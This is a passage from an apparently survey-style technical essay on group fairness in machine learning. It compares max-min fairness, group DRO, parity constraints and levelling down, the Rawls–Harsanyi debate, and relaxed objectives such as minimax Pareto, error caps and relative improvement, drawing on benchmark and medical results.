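The networks in these photograph and text experiments had already learned general features from other data. Newer medical systems often go further by freezing most of a large pretrained model and training only a small part on patient data. *FairMedFM* (2024) is a benchmark of 20 pretrained models, 17 medical imaging datasets and six methods for reducing unfairness. The paper describes research on the fairness of such models as still at an early stage.

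*FAST-CAD* (Sha, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combines group DRO with an attribute-predicting adversary to diagnose stroke from video and sound. Frozen pretrained networks extract the features, and only the part that combines them is trained. The 12 groups are combinations of age, sex and whether the patient is sitting or lying down. The table shows the effect of removing each component.

| Version | Overall AUC | Gap in AUC between best and worst group |
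|---|---|---|
| Both components | 92.5% | 3.1 points |
| Without group DRO | 91.5% | 5.9 points |
| Without the adversary | 90.3% | 5.6 points |
| Without the combined framework | 89.2% | 6.5 points |

In the reported results, group DRO raised overall AUC by one point and narrowed the gap between groups, but the rise is smaller than the variation between runs, and the table doesn't give the worst group's AUC for each version. The 2,430 patients in the main dataset are computer-generated characters whose symptoms follow rules that the developers chose, so the differences between groups may be much easier to remove than those between real patients. Sha and colleagues also tested the full system on 860 participants recorded under different conditions, where its worst-group AUC was 81.9%, but they don't report its result there without group DRO. This is too little evidence to say whether max-min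 training works better with frozen pretrained models.

### Why the photographs favour max-min training

On Waterbirds, classifying by the bird and ignoring the background works for every group. The image of a waterbird on land contains the information needed to classify it, but the group is so small that using this information barely lowers the average loss. Giving the group more weight changes what the network learns, with little loss of accuracy on the others. A hospital record at admission, however, may not contain enough information to predict who will die, and giving a group more weight can't add that information.

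Average-loss training also left much more room for improvement on the photographs than on the medical data. With standard settings, overall accuracy on CelebA was 94.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. In the Stanford predictions of death, the baseline had an AUC of 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men, and AUCs for racial and ethnic groups ranged from 0.80 to 0.84.

How the groups are defined also matters. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the groups depend on the true label, so Singh and colleagues' guarantee for average-loss training doesn't apply. In hospital data, the inputs often include demographic groups, or the network can partly infer them. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues cite research showing that chest X-rays contain information about a patient's race.

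Part of the gain on CelebA may also come from the network labelling more people blond. The smallest group is blond men, so accuracy in that group is the share of them labelled blond. A network can raise that share by using the label more often, without getting better at recognising hair colour. When Idrissi and colleagues balanced hair colour but not sex, worst-group accuracy rose from 79.7% to 82.9%, almost half of the improvement from group DRO. The medical studies rely heavily on AUC, which such a change would not improve.

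Yang and colleagues confirm that existing methods improve worst-group performance for some types of problem but not others. They distinguish spurious correlations, where a clue predicts the label in training but not in testing, from attribute imbalance, where some kinds of people or objects are rare in the training data. They classify Waterbirds and CelebA as having spurious correlations, and MIMIC-CXR as having only attribute imbalance. The classification does not perfectly predict where group DRO works well, since they also list MultiNLI as having only attribute imbalance, and group DRO had its clearest lead there.

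Medical images can also contain misleading clues. CXRMultisite, one of the chest X-ray datasets that Yang and colleagues use, has a spurious correlation, and its smallest group makes up 0.2% of the images. If a clinical model fails because of such a clue, the results on photographs suggest defining groups by both the clue and the diagnosis, and trying balanced data before group DRO.

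## Does helping the worst group also close the gaps between groups, and should it?

Helping the worse-served of two groups does not narrow the gap between them if the other group gains as much or more. A method that does narrow the gap can leave the worse-served group worse off than before. Whether the gap should be closed anyway depends largely on whether people are competing for what the classifier is used to allocate.

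### Where the two aims part

Lahoti and colleagues compared ARL with MinDiff, a parity method that adds a loss term for each protected attribute, here sex and race. MinDiff therefore used group labels in training, unlike ARL. Each cell in the table gives overall AUC followed by worst-group AUC.

| Dataset | Average loss | MinDiff | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.898 / 0.867 | 0.847 / 0.835 | 0.907 / 0.881 |
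| LSAC | 0.813 / 0.790 | 0.826 / 0.805 | 0.823 / 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.748 / 0.674 | 0.730 / 0.645 | 0.743 / 0.658 |

With MinDiff, false positive rates differed by 2 to 5 points between the sexes and by 1 to 19 points between races, depending on the dataset. Lahoti and colleagues describe this as a decrease but give no matching figures for ARL or average-loss training, so its size is unknown. On Adult and COMPAS, the worst-served group did worse under MinDiff than under average-loss training.

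"Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning" concludes that parity methods trade away performance in a way that ARL does not. Its own LSAC results don't fit this, because MinDiff raised both overall and worst-group AUC there, and by slightly more than ARL did. The comparison also mixes two kinds of measure, since false positive rates depend on the decision threshold and AUC does not. The experiment shows that narrowing a gap in one measure need not raise the minimum of another, but not what would have happened if MinDiff had aimed at equal AUC.

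The same paper's results for men and women on Adult show the opposite case, in which the worst-served group gains and the gap widens. Average-loss training gave both sexes an AUC of 0.882. ARL raised men's to 0.885 and women's to 0.930, which opened a gap of 4.5 points. Both groups were better off, so ARL is better by max-min fairness, but the average-loss model is better by strict parity of AUC. DRO with its original tuning lowered men's AUC to 0.848 and raised women's to 0.902, so it was worse than average-loss training on both the minimum and the gap.

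Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, found that racial groups became more equal while the worst-served group became worse off. He trained logistic regression on COMPAS and increased the objective's weight on the individuals with the highest losses. The highest individual loss fell and the groups' losses moved closer together, but the average group loss and the highest group loss both rose. The narrower equalized-odds gaps that Chai and colleagues measured could hide similar harm to the worst-served group.

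Max-min training can also close one gap and leave another open. Shah and colleagues, who treat qualified and unqualified members of each sex as separate groups, prove that at least one qualified group and one unqualified group share the highest error rate in their max-min solution, unless the classifier gives everyone the same answer. If only qualified people had the highest error rate, making the classifier more lenient would lower that rate until an unqualified group had the same one. But the two groups can be of different sexes. In a hiring filter, qualified women and unqualified men might both have an error rate of 25% while qualified men have one of 10%. The filter would still violate equal opportunity by 15 points.

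### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that parity methods routinely harm better-served groups without benefiting anyone. They imagine a lung cancer prediction system with lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. Recall (the true positive rate) is the share of future cancer cases that the system flags. The developer can raise it for Black patients by changing some uncertain "low risk" predictions to "high risk", which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. At some point there are too many false alarms to continue. If white patients still have higher recall, the developer can close the rest of the gap only by changing some of their predictions to "low risk", which leaves more of their cancers undetected without helping any Black patient.

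Parity methods tend to take this last step because a parity condition does not specify a level. Demographic parity holds if the classifier selects 0% of each group, or 40%, or 100%. Developers usually set the level by choosing the most accurate classifier that meets the condition, and changing uncertain predictions reduces accuracy the least. Selecting somebody who has a 45% chance of being a true positive, instead of rejecting them, raises the expected number of errors by only 0.10, from 0.45 to 0.55. For somebody with a 15% chance, the increase is 0.70. If one group has a selection rate of 30% and the other 10%, lifting the second group to 30% means selecting many people with low chances. Moving both rates toward the middle changes only uncertain cases in each group and usually reduces accuracy less.

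Mittelstadt and colleagues demonstrated this on the Adult data with Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit. They trained decision trees under each of three parity conditions. Enforcing demographic parity or equal true positive rates raised the relevant rate for women and lowered it for men. Enforcing equal true negative rates lowered the rate for women, who were the better-served group on that measure. In a second experiment, they gave men and women separate thresholds and traced the best available trade-offs between accuracy and demographic parity. Men's selection rate fell steadily as the gap between the groups closed.

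Their alternative is a minimum rate constraint, which requires every group to reach at least a chosen level of selection, recall or precision. Lowering one group's rate never helps satisfy it. When they raised the minimum selection rate on Adult, women's rate rose until it met men's, and then both rose together. For a given gap, this typically reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did. Over 75% of the people in Adult have a negative label, so a minimum selection rate of 100% would push accuracy below 25%. A milder version gave women the same selection rate as under demographic parity and left men's predictions unchanged. It was more accurate than demographic parity, but it did not close the gap.

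These results explain why levelling down happens, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does. The second experiment used only training data, because the curves on new data were noisier. Women also gained from demographic parity, so this was not the extreme case in which everybody loses. It still counts as levelling down because women could have had the same gain without any loss to men. That would have required a different threshold for each sex, and therefore knowing each person's sex at decision time, which is not always legal. As evidence of the extreme case, Mittelstadt and colleagues cite computer vision research in which most fairness methods narrowed the recall gap by lowering average recall in every group.

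Shah and colleagues propose the least-difference principle, a Rawlsian test of when a gap is objectionable. A gap counts against a classifier only if an available alternative would narrow it, raise no group's error rate, and lower the highest error rate. By this test, white patients' higher recall in the cancer example is acceptable once nothing more can be done for Black patients. The gap between men and women that ARL opened on Adult may also be acceptable, since returning to the original model would make both worse off.

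### The case for parity

The cancer example works because recall is not scarce, so finding cancer in one patient takes nothing from another. Jobs, university places and loans from a fixed budget are limited. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and a filter selects 30% of the men and 15% of the women for interview, 240 people in all. Raising the women's rate to 30% would take 60 more interviews. If the employer can hold only 240, equal rates mean selecting 24% of each group, so 36 fewer men and 36 more women get an interview. The men's loss makes the women's gain possible, so this is redistribution, not levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept such cases, which they call levelling the playing field. They mention college sport, where most colleges could not afford to fund every team as generously as the most prestigious men's teams.

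Competition can also leave the worst-off group with less even when its rate rises. Suppose a filter forwards 80 of 100 qualified men and 60 of 100 qualified women, and nobody else. A new version forwards 95 of the men and 65 of the women. The lowest true positive rate has risen from 60% to 65%, as max-min fairness asks. But if the employer then fills 40 jobs at random from the people forwarded, women can expect about 16 of them instead of 17. When people compete, their position relative to others matters to them, and the size of the gap directly affects that position.

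Some philosophers hold that equality is valuable in itself, even when inequality has no bad effects, but very few think it is the only thing of value. A pluralist can say that missing more cancers in white patients would be better in one respect, because it is more equal, but much worse overall. More often, defenders of equality point to its effects on how people live together. Large inequalities can encourage servility among those at the bottom and arrogance among those at the top, and measuring each group's accuracy doesn't capture these harms. Even if a classifier becomes more accurate for the worst-off group, people in that group could still conclude from a large remaining gap that it was built for somebody else.

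This argument does not support every way of closing a gap. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. The closure left all residents equally without public pools, and it expressed contempt for the city's Black residents. Mittelstadt and colleagues use such cases to show that US equality law has repeatedly accepted levelling down as a remedy, but they consider its status in EU law much more complicated. A legal duty of equal treatment can therefore require an organisation to close a gap that max-min fairness would permit, but the duty alone may not determine whether the organisation raises one group or lowers the other.

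Parity also has an advantage when the labels may be unreliable. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider demographic parity appropriate where past decisions were probably prejudiced and there is no agreed ground truth, as in much of hiring and lending. Max-min accuracy is of little use in such cases, and Mohri and colleagues give the example of biased salary data. The argument for parity is weaker where the labels are reliable, because demographic parity then forces errors whenever base rates differ between groups, as Zhao and Gordon's bound shows.

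### Harsanyi's objection to max-min

Max-min fairness escapes the levelling-down argument but faces other objections. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) objects that Rawls's difference principle, which underlies it, puts the worst-off person's interests ahead of everybody else's, even if that person has very little at stake and the others have a great deal. He describes a doctor with two pneumonia patients and enough antibiotic for one. The first patient is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug. The second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under the difference principle, the second patient gets the drug because he is worse off. Harsanyi thought that both utilitarianism and common sense favour the first, who would benefit far more.

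The same complaint applies to classifiers, and it is stronger when the worst-off group is small. In a population of one million with a minority of 1,000, one classifier might have an error rate of 20% for the minority and 5% for everyone else, and another 19.9% and 19%. Switching to the second prevents one error in the minority and adds 139,860 errors elsewhere, yet the max-min criterion ranks it higher. If the minority had 400,000 members, the switch would prevent 400 errors and add 84,000, and the ranking would be the same. As Rigobon puts it, the Rawlsian objective is "largely unconcerned with the majority".

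Rigobon also points out that max-min fairness for groups is Rawlsian only between groups. Inside each group it minimises average loss, as a utilitarian would. A person's priority therefore depends on how well the classifier serves their group on average, even if it serves that person much better or worse.

Another objection is that accuracy weights all mistakes equally. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of facial recognition. When police use it to search a crowd for wanted people, a false match can lead to an unjustified arrest. When a government uses it to check compliance with visa conditions, a failure to match can contribute to deportation. A max-min objective based on accuracy may therefore protect a group with many trivial errors over one with a few disastrous ones. A designer can answer this objection by measuring harm instead of accuracy. Harsanyi's objection would still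 apply, because he objects to giving the worst-off group priority, however "worst-off" is measured.

### Rawlsian and prioritarian replies

Rawls replied to Harsanyi's objections in 1974. According to Harsanyi's postscript, which quotes the reply, Rawls said that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and does not govern how a doctor treats patients or a university its students. Harsanyi called this a singularly inept defence. He scaled up the antibiotic case by asking whether a whole health system should favour the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill. He also asked how many people a situation must involve before different moral principles apply.

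Harsanyi is right that the number of people cannot settle the matter, but Rawls can base his reply on the special role of basic institutions instead. Either way, the reply is a problem for max-min fairness in machine learning, because it leaves most classifiers without support from Rawls's theory. If the principle does not govern how a doctor treats patients, it does not obviously govern the software that advises the doctor.

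A second reply is that Rawls did not make a mistake about rational choice. Rawls and Harsanyi both asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Harsanyi gave the chooser an equal chance of being anyone, which leads to maximising average utility. In the earlier example with three classifiers, this chooser would prefer 95/75 to 88/80, because the chance of suffering an error is 7% rather than 12.8%. Rawls did not allow the chooser to use probabilities in this way. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, traces the disagreement to different moral ideals. Rawls's version models autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's models impersonality by adding up everybody's utility. If Moehler is right, Harsanyi's examples show what we give up by following Rawls's ideals, but they do not show that Rawls made an error in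 decision theory.

A third reply develops the idea of reciprocity. In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) argues that both Rawls and the utilitarians overlook a morally significant question, which is whether particular people are better or worse off than they could have been. He thinks a defence of the difference principle that considers this can justify the principle to each person. The argument is difficult to apply to classifiers because the 139,860 people with new errors in the example above are also worse off than they could have been. A designer would have to explain to them why one person's gain outweighs their losses.

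Prioritarians avoid the problem by giving up absolute priority. They hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that a large enough benefit to better-off people can outweigh it. Moving from 95/75 to 88/80 prevents five errors in the smaller group for every 63 it adds in the larger one. A prioritarian would favour the move only if an error in the smaller group counted at least 12.6 times as much, and few people would set the weight that high for minor errors. Prioritarianism is the more plausible view in such cases, but it requires someone to choose the weight, which max-min fairness does not. Harsanyi himself granted that maximin can be a useful approximation in fields such as income taxation, partly because it needs fewer detailed comparisons of people's utility. He also thought maximin agrees with utilitarianism in most situations.

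### A diagnostic test and a hiring filter

The table applies these views to a cancer test where every positive result can be followed up, and to a hiring filter with a fixed number of interviews. The test's score is assumed to balance missed cancers against false alarms. If the score were recall alone, a test could achieve perfect recall in every group by flagging everyone.

| View | Diagnostic test | Hiring filter |
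|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Minimise total harm, counting every patient equally | Interview the people whose selection would do the most good overall |
| Prioritarian | Accept somewhat more total harm if the worst-off patients gain enough | Give extra weight to applicants who are worse off, within limits |
| Minimum rates | Bring every group up to a set standard | Guarantee each group a set interview rate, if there are enough places |
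| Max-min | Raise the lowest group score, whatever the others lose | Raise the lowest interview rate among qualified applicants |
| Strict parity | Equalise scores, even by making the test worse for some | Equalise interview rates among qualified applicants |

For the test, only strict parity requires the developer to miss more cancers in one group when no other group benefits. The other views differ on how much one group should give up for another's gain. If follow-up scans are limited, however, lowering one group's rate of positive results can free scans for another.

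Max-min fairness and parity can lead to the same result for the filter. Suppose the employer knows who is qualified and can decide how many interviews each group gets. If the total is fixed, the employer can raise the lowest interview rate only by taking places from the group with the higher rate, and can keep doing so until the rates are equal. This result depends on measuring fairness by a qualified applicant's chance of an interview. A filter that instead maximises the lowest group accuracy may leave a large gap in those chances. A follower of Rawls would have a further reason to object to that gap, because fair equality of opportunity takes priority over the difference principle in his theory.

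## How can the objective be relaxed to lose less accuracy?

In the example with the shared setting t, max-min training raises overall error from 13.4% to 30.1%, and the last part of that increase barely helps the worse-off group. A developer can avoid much of the increase by relaxing the objective. The right relaxation depends on what causes the loss of accuracy, because a method that fixes one cause may not fix the others.

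### Needless harm to other groups

As the earlier tie between the 88/80 and 80/80 classifiers showed, the plain max-min objective can accept a classifier that serves the other groups worse than necessary. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez and colleagues rule out such classifiers by choosing only among Pareto-efficient ones:

h\* = arg min (over h in P) of max (over groups g) of L_g(h),

where P is the set of Pareto-efficient classifiers. The restriction costs the worst-off group nothing, because for every wasteful classifier there is an efficient one that is at least as good for every group.

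Minimising a weighted sum of the group losses always gives an efficient classifier if every weight is positive. The paper's algorithm, APStar, searches for the right weights:

1. Train a classifier with the current weights.
2. Mark every group whose loss is at or above the lowest worst-group loss found so far.
3. Shift some weight to the marked groups, in equal parts, and repeat. The shifts get smaller while the worst-group loss fails to improve.

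Under typical settings, if two groups have weights of 0.5 each, marking the second group changes the weights to 0.25 and 0.75, and marking it again changes them to 0.17 and 0.83. Martinez and colleagues found that the search converges in practice but have no proof that it always does.

They tested the method on two medical tasks. One is predicting deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, with eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. The other is sorting photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, each treated as a group.

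| Training | Deaths, overall accuracy | Deaths, worst group | Skin, overall accuracy | Skin, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 89.5% | 19.0% | 78.5% | 2.6% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4% | 66.8% | 70.1% | 52.6% |
| Minimax Pareto | 76.2% | 72.6% | 64.7% | 56.9% |

These gains are far larger than those in the hospital studies described earlier, but here the groups depend on the true label. A model that predicts survival for almost everyone is accurate overall and wrong about most of the patients who die. Much of the improvement probably comes from predicting death and rare diagnoses more often, so it is weak evidence about differences by age or ethnicity. The condition also doesn't limit how much overall accuracy can be lost. On the skin lesions, compared with equal sampling, minimax Pareto training gained 4.3 points for the worst group but lost 5.4 points overall.

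The same experiment includes an example of needless harm. When the researchers adjusted the minimax Pareto model's predictions of death to equalise accuracy across groups, the gap narrowed from 17.1 to 11.4 points, but overall accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.4% and the worst group's accuracy fell from 72.6% to 72.0%.

*Blind Pareto Fairness*, also by Martinez and colleagues, applies the idea to unknown groups. Like DRO, it protects the worst-off set of people above a minimum size, but it also requires the classifier to be efficient for everyone outside that set. This avoids needless harm to the rest of the population. But if the minimum size is too small, the only max-min solution is still a uniform classifier, as in the collapse described earlier.

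### Ties between more than two groups

With three or more groups, even efficient classifiers can tie under max-min fairness. For example, a classifier with group error rates of 30%, 25% and 2% ranks equally with one whose rates are 30%, 24% and 20%. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) applies the leximin tie-break to such cases.

Leximin picks the second classifier here, although the middle group gains only one point and the third group loses 18. It can therefore make the same poor trade as max-min fairness, but for the second-worst group instead of the worst. If the groups are equally large, breaking the tie by lowest overall error would pick the first classifier instead. Leximin prevents pointless harm, such as corrupting answers for a better-served group, but it doesn't reliably save accuracy.

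Exact leximin is also sensitive to small estimation errors. Suppose a developer can randomly mix two classifiers, one with errors of 50%, 50% and 0% in three groups and the other with 52%, 0% and 50%. Exact leximin uses only the first, since any use of the second pushes the highest error above 50%. But if the developer misjudges the lowest achievable maximum and allows 51%, an even mixture becomes acceptable. Its expected errors are 51%, 25% and 25%, so a one-point mistake about the first group raises the third group's error from 0% to 25%.

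*Lexicographically Fair Learning* therefore defines an approximate version that tolerates such mistakes. It also replaces the non-convex limits on the second-highest or third-highest error with limits on the sum of errors in every pair of groups, every set of three, and so on. There are exponentially many of these sums, but a computer can check them quickly because the largest sum for any number of groups always comes from the groups with the highest errors. The paper proves that if each group has enough examples, a model that is approximately fair in this sense on the training data is also approximately fair in the population.

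### A cap on every group's error

A more direct answer to a poor exchange rate is to stop before the last, most expensive improvements. Diana and colleagues do this in *Minimax Group Fairness* with a cap, γ:

minimise overall error, subject to L_g(h) ≤ γ for every group g.

At the lowest cap that any model can meet, this is max-min fairness with ties broken by overall error, and at a high enough cap it becomes ordinary average-loss training. The table shows the results for the example with the shared setting t, where group A makes up 80% of the population. The last column shows how many points overall error falls for each point the cap rises, for a very small increase from that row's cap.

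| Cap | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error | Saving per point of cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.1% (max-min) | 30.1% | 30.1% | 30.1% | 12.8 |
| 31.8% | 19.7% | 31.8% | 22.1% | 2.6 |
| 35.0% | 12.5% | 35.0% | 17.0% | 1.0 |
| 40.0% | 7.6% | 40.0% | 14.1% | 0.3 |
| None | 5.6% | 44.7% | 13.4% | 0 |

Compared with max-min training, a cap of 31.8% lowers overall error by eight points, and group B gives up only 1.7 points.

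To find the capped model, Diana and colleagues give each group a penalty λ_g, which starts at zero. In every round, the learner minimises the sum of (p_g + λ_g) × L_g(h), where p_g is the group's share of the population. The penalty then changes to

λ_g = the larger of 0 and λ_g + η × (L_g(h) − γ),

so it rises while the group is above the cap and falls while the group is below it. Once the process settles, the penalty equals the last column of the table. For group B and a cap of 31.8%, it is 2.6. A developer can therefore read the price of the cap from the training run.

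The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the one for MinimaxFair. To come within ε of both the cap and the lowest possible overall error, the algorithm needs up to

T = (1/ε² + 2m)² / (4ε²)

rounds for m groups. With two groups and ε = 0.05, that is about 16 million rounds, compared with 139 for MinimaxFair. This is a worst case, and the method may converge far sooner on real data. The COMPAS results described earlier show that even a slightly looser cap can save several points of overall error.

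A developer can also limit the exchange rate. Martinez and colleagues suggest limiting the ratio between the group weights. In the example, the ratio of B's weight to A's equals the number of points A's error rises for each point B's falls. A limit of 3.5 gives the same classifier as a cap of 31.8%. Because A has four times as many people as B, this limit allows at most 14 extra errors in A for each error prevented in B.

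When the data change, a cap still holds the worst-off group's error to the same limit, however much accuracy the other groups lose. A ratio fixes how much accuracy the others may lose for a given gain to the worst-off group, as a prioritarian would, but it doesn't guarantee that group any particular result.

### Groups that differ in difficulty

Some groups are harder to predict than others, and neither limit corrects for this. One way to do so is to minimise the largest regret across groups. A group's regret is its loss minus r\*_g, the lowest loss that any available model achieves for that group. A group then counts as badly off only to the extent that another available model would reduce its loss.

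Han and colleagues go a step further and measure the share of its possible improvement that each group receives. Their objective, maximin relative improvement, chooses the model f that maximises the smallest value of

(r0_g − R_g(f)) / (r0_g − r\*_g),

where R_g(f) is the group's loss and r0_g is its loss under a simple baseline, such as making the same prediction for everyone. A share of 0 means that the model is no better than the baseline for that group, and a share of 1 means that it is as good as the group's own best model.

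The next table compares these objectives in the two-group example, using a coin toss with a 50% error rate as the baseline.

| Objective | t | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.14 | 5.6% | 44.7% | 13.4% |
| Smallest maximum regret | 0.45 | 11.1% | 36.1% | 16.1% |
| Maximin relative improvement | 0.55 | 14.1% | 34.0% | 18.1% |
| Max-min | 0.92 | 30.1% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

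Under the regret objective, both groups are 6.1 points short of their own best result. Under the relative improvement objective, each group gets about 80% of its possible gain over a coin toss.

In the earlier variant where B's error is ten points higher at every setting, max-min training moves to t = 1. The regret solution stays at t = 0.45, because B's best possible error also rises by ten points. Relative improvement moves to t = 0.63, because B can now gain at most ten points over a coin toss instead of 20, so each point is a larger share of its possible gain.

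Regret has its own weakness when one group has little to gain. In the North Dakota example from Han and colleagues, age predicts income much better for non-white workers. Under the regret objective, non-white workers got 82% of their possible improvement and white workers got −74%, which is worse than a constant prediction. The two shortfalls were nearly equal in absolute terms because the possible improvement was about ten times larger for non-white workers, so 18% of theirs was about as much as 174% of white workers'. Under the relative improvement objective, both groups got 57%.

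Optimizing for relative improvement can't leave any group worse off than the baseline, provided that the baseline is one of the available models. The baseline gives every group a share of zero, so the best model's lowest share can't be negative. This guarantee is weak because the baseline is a constant guess. In the two-group example, group A's error still rises from 5.6% under average-loss training to 14.1%. Han and colleagues advise against replacing the constant guess with a trained model that already balances the groups, because the denominator would then no longer measure how much the features can improve predictions for each group.

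The ratio also becomes unstable when the possible improvement is tiny. If the best model could lower group A's error from 50% to 5%, but another group's only from 50% to 49%, then half a point of error for the other group counts as much as 22.5 points for group A. A small mistake in estimating the other group's lowest possible error could then decide which model the developer chooses.

For two groups, relative improvement corresponds to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a classical solution to bargaining problems. It is the only rule that is efficient, treats the groups alike, does not depend on the scale on which each group's loss is measured, and never leaves a group worse off when new models become available that don't change the other group's best result. With more than two groups, no rule has all four properties. In that case, Han and colleagues apply leximin to the shares, but they leave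 open how to compute the result efficiently.

The experiments used regression, so they give no figure for classification accuracy. The differences between groups shrank with more features. In California, the possible improvement for white workers was 2.14 times that for non-white workers when age was the only feature, but 1.14 times with four features. In North Dakota, the ratio was still only 0.32.

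### Outliers and doubtful labels

All the objectives above assume that the recorded labels are correct, and methods that don't use group labels are especially vulnerable to labeling errors. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) found that DRO was unstable and performed relatively poorly on large datasets, partly because of outliers. It therefore discards the small share of examples with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest.

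For example, if DRO protects the worst 20% of a batch of 1,000 examples and DORO discards 5%, DORO first removes the 50 examples with the highest losses, and the adversary then chooses from the remaining 950. Zhai and colleagues report better performance and stability than with DRO. However, an example can have a high loss because its label is wrong or because the model is failing a small minority, and DORO doesn't distinguish between the two. If a badly served group makes up 3% of the data, discarding 5% could remove all of it. A developer therefore has to keep the discarded share well below the size of the smallest group that needs protection, which is hard when the groups are unknown.

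Chai and colleagues drop the max-min objective and change the labels instead. They first tested this on New Adult, which records exact incomes. They replaced the yes-or-no label for incomes above $50,000 with a graded label based on how far the income was from the threshold. Accuracy stayed at about 85%, while the equalized-odds gap between the sexes fell from 16.7 to 12.4 points and the gap between races from 13.2 to 10.1. Randomly graded labels had little effect, so the improvement seems to come from the information about borderline cases.

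Most datasets have no such information, so Chai and colleagues take the grades from a large network that they deliberately overfit to the training data. A smaller student network then minimises

α × loss against the teacher's prediction + (1 − α) × loss against the recorded label.

In the attractiveness task on CelebA, this lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 80.8% and the equalized-odds gap between the sexes from 26.4 to 10.6 points. That is a good trade-off by the parity standard, but not necessarily by the max-min standard.

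Chai and colleagues interpret the method as giving less weight to examples that the student gets wrong and more to difficult ones that it gets right. They base this on the ratio between the two losses, but the gradient determines the strength of a training update. For cross-entropy, the push on the student's score is the target minus the student's prediction. If a person's recorded label is 1 and the student predicts 20%, training on that label gives a push of 0.8. If the teacher predicts 40% and α is 0.5, the target falls to 0.7 and the push to 0.5. Graded labels weaken an example's influence when the teacher gives its recorded label a low probability. But an overfitted teacher may have memorised wrong labels. If it predicts 98% for this person, the push is still 0.79, so the method offers almost no protection against a wrong label.

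VFair, the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps the recorded labels and looks for the lowest variance of individual losses among models whose mean loss is about as low as that of average-loss training. The variance matters because it limits how badly any group can do. If a group makes up a share p of the population, its mean loss can exceed the overall mean by at most

standard deviation of the losses × √((1 − p) / p).

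If a group makes up a fifth of the population, its mean loss can exceed the overall mean by at most two standard deviations of the loss. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) also penalises spread in the losses, but it can increase the mean loss a lot to reduce that spread.

Wang and colleagues found that VFair made regression models substantially fairer but usually did little for classification, because accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the decision threshold. If a model makes two correct predictions with probabilities of 55% and 95%, changing both to 75% makes their losses equal but leaves accuracy the same. This fits the mostly tiny worst-group gains in the benchmark results described earlier.

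### When one model can't serve everyone

Sometimes the conflict exists only because all groups share a model. In the two-group example, a developer who could set t separately for each group would use t = 0 for A and t = 1 for B. The errors would be 5% for A, 30% for B, and 10% overall. The overall error is lower than with any shared setting, and B's error is as low as it can be.

FairSDE, a 2025 method, uses such group-specific experts only where they help. This restriction makes sense because a separate model isn't always an improvement. Diana and colleagues point out in *Lexicographically Fair Learning* that a separate model can't make up for a small sample from its group with data from related groups, as a shared model can. As mentioned earlier, separate models also need group labels at decision time and groups that don't overlap.

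Deciding where an expert helps also takes data. Suppose the shared model has a 34% error rate for a group and the expert has 30%, both measured on 100 people. The difference is four people, which could easily be chance. A cautious developer would keep the shared model until a larger sample confirmed the improvement.

*Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) describes ROME, an alternative that learns hidden groups from the data instead of taking them from labels. Protected attributes can help define the groups during development, even when their direct use in group-specific models is restricted. The hidden groups don't have to match any protected group, so the paper uses known combinations of attributes only to check the results.

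### What a developer has to choose and measure

Every method in this section requires a decision about whom to protect. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) compares a model trained to protect known demographic groups with one trained to protect unknown groups, using US census data on employment. The model for known groups did worse than the other model on the worst-off group that could be formed from all the data. The paper concludes that protecting unknown groups does less harm than protecting the wrong ones. This result comes from a single dataset in federated learning, and the collapses described earlier show that protecting unknown groups can also greatly reduce accuracy.

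Next, the developer needs group labels for at least some of the data. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) classifies methods by whether they use these labels for training, for validation or not at all. Labeling a small validation set is much cheaper than labeling everyone, and it is enough to compare finished models.

Comparing three losses for each group helps diagnose the problem: those of the average-loss model, the best model trained for that group alone, and a constant prediction. If the group's own model does no better than the average-loss model, changing the weights probably won't help, and the developer should look for better features or more data. If its own model does much better, a cap or a separate expert may be worthwhile. If even its own model barely beats a constant prediction, relative improvement will be unreliable.

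To choose a cap, the developer can train models with several values and plot overall error against worst-group error. The developer should judge how much loss is acceptable by how an error would harm a person in each group. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* recommends considering both overall and worst-group performance. The final figures should come from data that was not used to choose the cap.

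Recall figures for the worst-off group need margins of error. *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* had only 9 to 13 diabetic patients over the age of 50 in each test set, so one more detection changed recall for that group by about 8 to 11 points. Across five runs, the gap between age groups narrowed in three, widened in one and stayed the same in one. On average it narrowed by 2.5 points, less than the standard deviation between runs. With so few patients, a developer can't tell whether a relaxed objective has protected the worst-off group or given up part of that group's gain.
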